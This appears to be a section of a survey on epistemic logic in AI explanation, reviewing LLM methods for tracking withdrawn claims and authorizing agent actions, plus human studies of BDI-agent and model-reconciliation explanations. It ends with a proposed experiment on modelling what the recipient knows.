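Another way to deal with the size of the full model is to check only the current conversation or decision. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for long conversations, where a language model may keep relying on a claim that someone has withdrawn. A language model classifies each remark as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supposing or revising. A program then records which claims depend on which others and whether each still stands. Before the system makes a new statement, the program traces these dependencies back and accepts the statement only if everything it depends on still stands.

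He and colleagues tested the method with five language models on streams of facts, 35–40% of which were later replaced. Compared with a system that searched the stream for relevant passages, the method raised accuracy on questions about a single fact from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. On questions that required linking several facts, it raised accuracy from 0.04–0.13 to 0.64–0.74. In these tests, the program received the updates in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text of the shorter streams, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

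Ordinary conversation was harder. On long conversations about many topics, the method scored 0.249 against 0.202 when some of the evidence had changed, but 0.347 against 0.353 when none had. In an invented conversation between engineers, the best of four language models classified only 63% of the remarks exactly right. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

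The paper defines K and B over possible worlds, but the check evaluates neither operator. It uses only the links and the record of which claims still stand. This saves a lot of computation, because the engineers' conversation involved 15 basic statements and therefore up to 32,768 worlds, and each new statement could double that number. Following the links takes time proportional to the size of the record. The results therefore support keeping track of reasons, but they don't test whether the knowledge operator is useful.

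*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) comes closer to using knowledge, although its rule does not need the symbol K. Three language models read a report of a software flaw and fill in a five-field form, where they may answer "unknown". If they disagree about a field, the system marks it as conflicting. The system then considers every way of filling in the unresolved fields and acts only if its policy prescribes the same action for all of them. This rule works like the program that lends if K(*accept*), with the completed forms as possible worlds.

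In one case, two models classified the flaw as confirmed exploitable, and the third returned "unknown". A majority vote would have recorded the flaw as exploitable and led to an immediate patch. With the field left open, the policy allowed three different actions, so the system did nothing.

Shan and colleagues replayed 36 recorded cases, in 12 of which the right response was to do nothing. Their rule never triggered an action in those 12, while majority voting triggered one. In the other 24 cases, where action was needed, their rule triggered it in 17 and voting in 20. A difference of one wrong action is weak evidence, but the general pattern is supported by a theorem that, like the earlier rule about adding worlds, shows that leaving more possibilities open when combining answers can never lead to more actions. The action is guaranteed to be right only if the true state is among the completed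 forms. If all three models make the same mistake, the true state is missing, as in the example of the dog without its bell.

### A test of an extracted model

To find out whether usable models are possible, someone would have to extract one from a trained system and test whether the knowledge attributed to the system in that model predicts what the system does in new situations. Suppose a neural network controls the robot at the door. The engineer could treat recorded situations as worlds and call two of them indistinguishable if they put the network in the same internal state. But the numbers inside a network are almost never exactly the same in two situations, so by this definition the network would count as knowing nearly everything. If she counts states as the same when they are close enough, the relation is no longer transitive, and positive introspection can fail. She would therefore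 have to choose a threshold, and perhaps a weaker logic than S5, before the test.

She would then use the model to predict when the robot will go through the door and when it will try the handle in new situations. In some of these, the robot should get its information in an unfamiliar way, such as from a radio signal instead of the handle. In others, a usual clue, such as the green light, should be misleading. She should compare these predictions with those of an ordinary classifier trained on the same records to predict the robot's actions without reference to knowledge. If the epistemic model did better, especially in the unfamiliar situations, that would be good evidence that it had captured what the robot knows. If the classifier did just as well, the knowledge operator would not have helped her predict the robot's actions.

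## Whether these explanations help people

An explanation can follow from a correct model and still not help the person who receives it. Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out whether they help, and little of the work in logic discussed so far includes such tests. The main exceptions are research on model reconciliation and Vasileiou's related work.

Most of the other evidence comes from research on BDI agents, which are programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief in this sense is a condition that the program checks before it acts. The studies mostly test whether people like explanations that mention the program's beliefs, and very few test whether an explanation works better when the explainer takes account of what the recipient believes.

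### Explanations that mention the machine's beliefs

Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, asked 468 people in the UK about an imaginary household robot. Each participant read descriptions of 28 of the robot's actions, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. For "The robot prepared a meal", the belief explanation was "It was close to a usual mealtime". Other explanations gave the robot's goal, combined the belief and the goal, or just restated the action. Everyone saw seven explanations of each type, so the total rating for a type could range from 7 to 49.

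| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| belief and goal | 42 |
| belief | 38 |
| goal | 36 |
| the action restated | 20 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one between belief and goal. The participants also agreed fairly well about the order. The published test statistic gives a Kendall's W of about 0.45, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

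In a further analysis, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each participant's score for restated actions from their other scores, and belief explanations then scored significantly higher than goal explanations. But subtracting the same number from both scores cannot change which is higher. The result probably became significant because the new test compared three types of explanation instead of four, which makes it easier for a small difference to reach significance. The safest conclusion is that people want a reason and prefer two reasons to one.

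These ratings provide little evidence about possible-worlds models. The explanations came from a diagram of the robot's goals, actions and beliefs, and participants would have given the sentence about the mealtime the same rating however the robot had produced it. They also never had to use what they had read, for example to predict when the robot would next cook.

Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* also found that single-factor explanations were too short. Participants particularly liked explanations that included the agent's preferences, such as preferring one kind of coffee to another. Neither K nor B represents a preference, so a logic of knowledge and belief would need something extra to produce these explanations.

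Some researchers have looked for differences between the people who receive explanations. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) compared goal-based and belief-based explanations for children and adults in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*. Kaptein argues in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that explanations should be personalised because people differ in which type they prefer. Kopecka and colleagues found that people who tend to explain behaviour by how a person and her surroundings interact gave higher ratings to explanations that included both a belief and a goal.

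Age and thinking style are not the same as knowledge. Kopecka and colleagues point out that a goal is usually easier to guess from an action than a belief is. In a formal account of the recipient's knowledge, whether this holds depends on what she can see. Someone looking at the kitchen clock learns nothing from "It was close to a usual mealtime", but someone who comes home later might. Everyone in the study had the same information, so the ratings cannot test this.

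### When an explanation is worse than none

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included a group that got no explanations. In the paper's running example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it took the card has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it took its own card rather than someone else's, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

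In the experiment, Winikoff randomly assigned people to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed answers from 104 of them. The participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

- On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. Both differences were significant.
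- Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.
- In two of the six scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none.
- People who got contrastive explanations rated their own understanding significantly higher than people who got full ones in only one scenario, with p = 0.04.

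The last result is weak, because six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time even if the type of explanation made no difference. Winikoff did not ask the group without explanations how well they understood the system, so the study cannot show whether explanations even made people feel they understood it better. The study could also have missed a real benefit, because with about 35 people in each group, a comparison has a good chance of detecting only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more.

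The participants' preferences are more relevant to epistemic logic. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. Winikoff suggests that people may not have expected it to throw the pancake. The explanation also left out that the pancake was ready to turn. If Winikoff is right, the explanation failed because it answered a question the participants did not have, and a system that represented their expectations could have avoided this. Winikoff recommends a simpler remedy, which is to let users say which alternative they have in mind.

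Explanations can also change what people do. Kaptein concludes that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often if it does not explain them. Winikoff reports a similar result from the same research group, which speculated that people were put off by information they already had. If so, that is a practical reason to track what the recipient knows. But following fewer suggestions is not always bad, since a good explanation might help someone see that a suggestion does not suit her.

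The closest evidence on whether explanations improve judgement is a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff describes. Participants who got contrastive explanations showed no better understanding of an autonomous vehicle than those who got ordinary answers to "why" questions, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### How people explain things to a teammate with the wrong map

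Chakraborti and colleagues followed up their theory of model reconciliation with two experiments. In one, 22 people played a rescue robot. Each saw the true map of a building, the robot's route and a teammate's map, which could be wrong about where rubble blocked the way. For each of 12 routes, they had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available.

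Twelve participants had no further instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible and mostly marked the smallest set of changes that made the route optimal. Few people in either group marked only the changes needed to make the route passable. Those changes alone would not have shown that the route was better than others.

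People used the difference between the two maps, as the theory predicts, but left out irrelevant differences only when told to. This is evidence against making minimality part of the definition of an explanation, as reconciliation, abductive explanation and Halpern and Pearl's definition all do in some form. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people marked everything because there were few differences and no time limit. If so, people may keep explanations short because communicating takes effort, which is how Harding and colleagues treat brevity.

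The task also encouraged participants to explain things the way the theory does, because the researchers showed them how to mark changes on a map before they began. More participants agreed that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written comments comparing the cost of the route with that of the alternatives. Others left out a correction if the teammate would discover it by watching the robot drive through a passage that was supposed to be blocked. Those participants were considering what the teammate would know later as well as what he knew at the time.

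Harding and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg on the habit of citing facts the listener already knows. The map experiment could hardly have revealed this habit, because a mark on the map normally corrected something. Chakraborti and colleagues also did not report asking anyone to explain the same route to two teammates with different maps, which would be the most direct way to see how people adapt an explanation to the listener.

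### Whether recipients can use the corrections

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw the robot's route and a map that might be wrong, and judged whether the route was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, in the form of corrections to their map, or skip the question. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation.

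Participants who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer. When the corrections proved that the route was optimal, someone could have answered correctly by trusting the robot and ignoring the map, because the right answer was always "optimal". But some explanations showed only that the route was passable, and participants mostly recognised that these did not prove it was the best, which suggests that they were reading the corrections.

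People did not always ask for an explanation when the theory predicted they would. Under the study's scoring, asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. About 40% of the time, people did not ask even though the robot's route was not the best on their own map. About a third of the time, they asked even though the route was already the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route. A robot that waits for a question, or speaks only when the two maps lead to different routes, would therefore misjudge when many people need help.

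*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites evidence of this kind for the view that reconciliation is "a natural and effective approach" for explaining plans. The experiment supports the modest claim that people can understand map corrections and draw the right conclusion from them. It does not show that the robot needed to know what was on the commander's map. The robot could have sent its own map, which requires no model of the recipient and might have worked just as well for a small building. The researchers gave participants the incorrect maps, so the experiment also did not test whether a robot could find out what a person believes.

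Other studies of planning and logic-based explanation have relied partly or wholly on user satisfaction. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* reports a highly significant difference in satisfaction between two groups of users (t = 5.57), but some participants thought the explanations were incomplete, and one wanted to see the logic behind choosing a particular action. Vasileiou reports high comprehension and satisfaction in several studies of explanations computed from both a system's knowledge base and a user's. Comprehension is the better measure, but showing that the user's knowledge base contributed to a high score requires a comparison with explanations computed without that knowledge base.

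### An experiment on the recipient's knowledge

Researchers could test directly whether these explanations help people by explaining the same decisions with and without a model of the recipient's knowledge, then asking recipients to predict new decisions. For example, using the lender's program with three features, they could teach half the participants only that a guarantor is enough for a loan, and the other half only that a permanent job and a sufficient income together are enough. Everyone would then hear about the same applicant, who has all three features and gets the loan.

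Each of these two routes to a loan gives an abductive explanation of the approval, and each participant already knows one route. The table applies to a participant who thinks the route she learned is the only one until she hears otherwise, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning. She predicts the loan decision for eight kinds of applicant, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features.

| What she has learned is enough | The explanation that is new to her | Correct predictions without it | Correct predictions with it |
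|---|---|---|---|
| a permanent job and a sufficient income | the applicant has a guarantor | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| a guarantor | the applicant has a permanent job and a sufficient income | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A program that models each participant's knowledge would send each participant the explanation that is new to her, and the average score would be 8. A program without such a model might pick an explanation at random, for an average of 7. A third group should get the explanations chosen for participants who had learned the other route. Their average would be 6, the same as with no explanation. Because the first and third groups get the same set of explanations, differences in length or wording could not account for a difference in their scores.

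Another group should get both explanations. In this small example they would also score 8, without anyone modeling what they knew. The model becomes useful only if there are too many explanations to send, as there were for the German credit applicants. The real experiment should therefore use a program with dozens of explanations per decision and limit how many each person gets.

A list of what each participant has been told, called a belief base, would lead to the same choices here, so even a clear benefit would not show that the model has to use possible worlds. The two methods differ when someone has the premises but has not drawn the conclusion. Suppose participants learn that all nurses have permanent jobs and, separately, that a permanent job and a sufficient income are enough for a loan. A possible-worlds model implies that they already know a nurse with a sufficient income will get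 a loan, so a program that used it would leave this conclusion out. A program that used a belief base would state the conclusion because it is not on the list. If participants who are given the conclusion predict decisions about nurses better than those who are not, the assumption of logical omniscience is making the explanations worse. If they do no better, participants probably worked out the conclusion for themselves, and the shorter explanation was enough.
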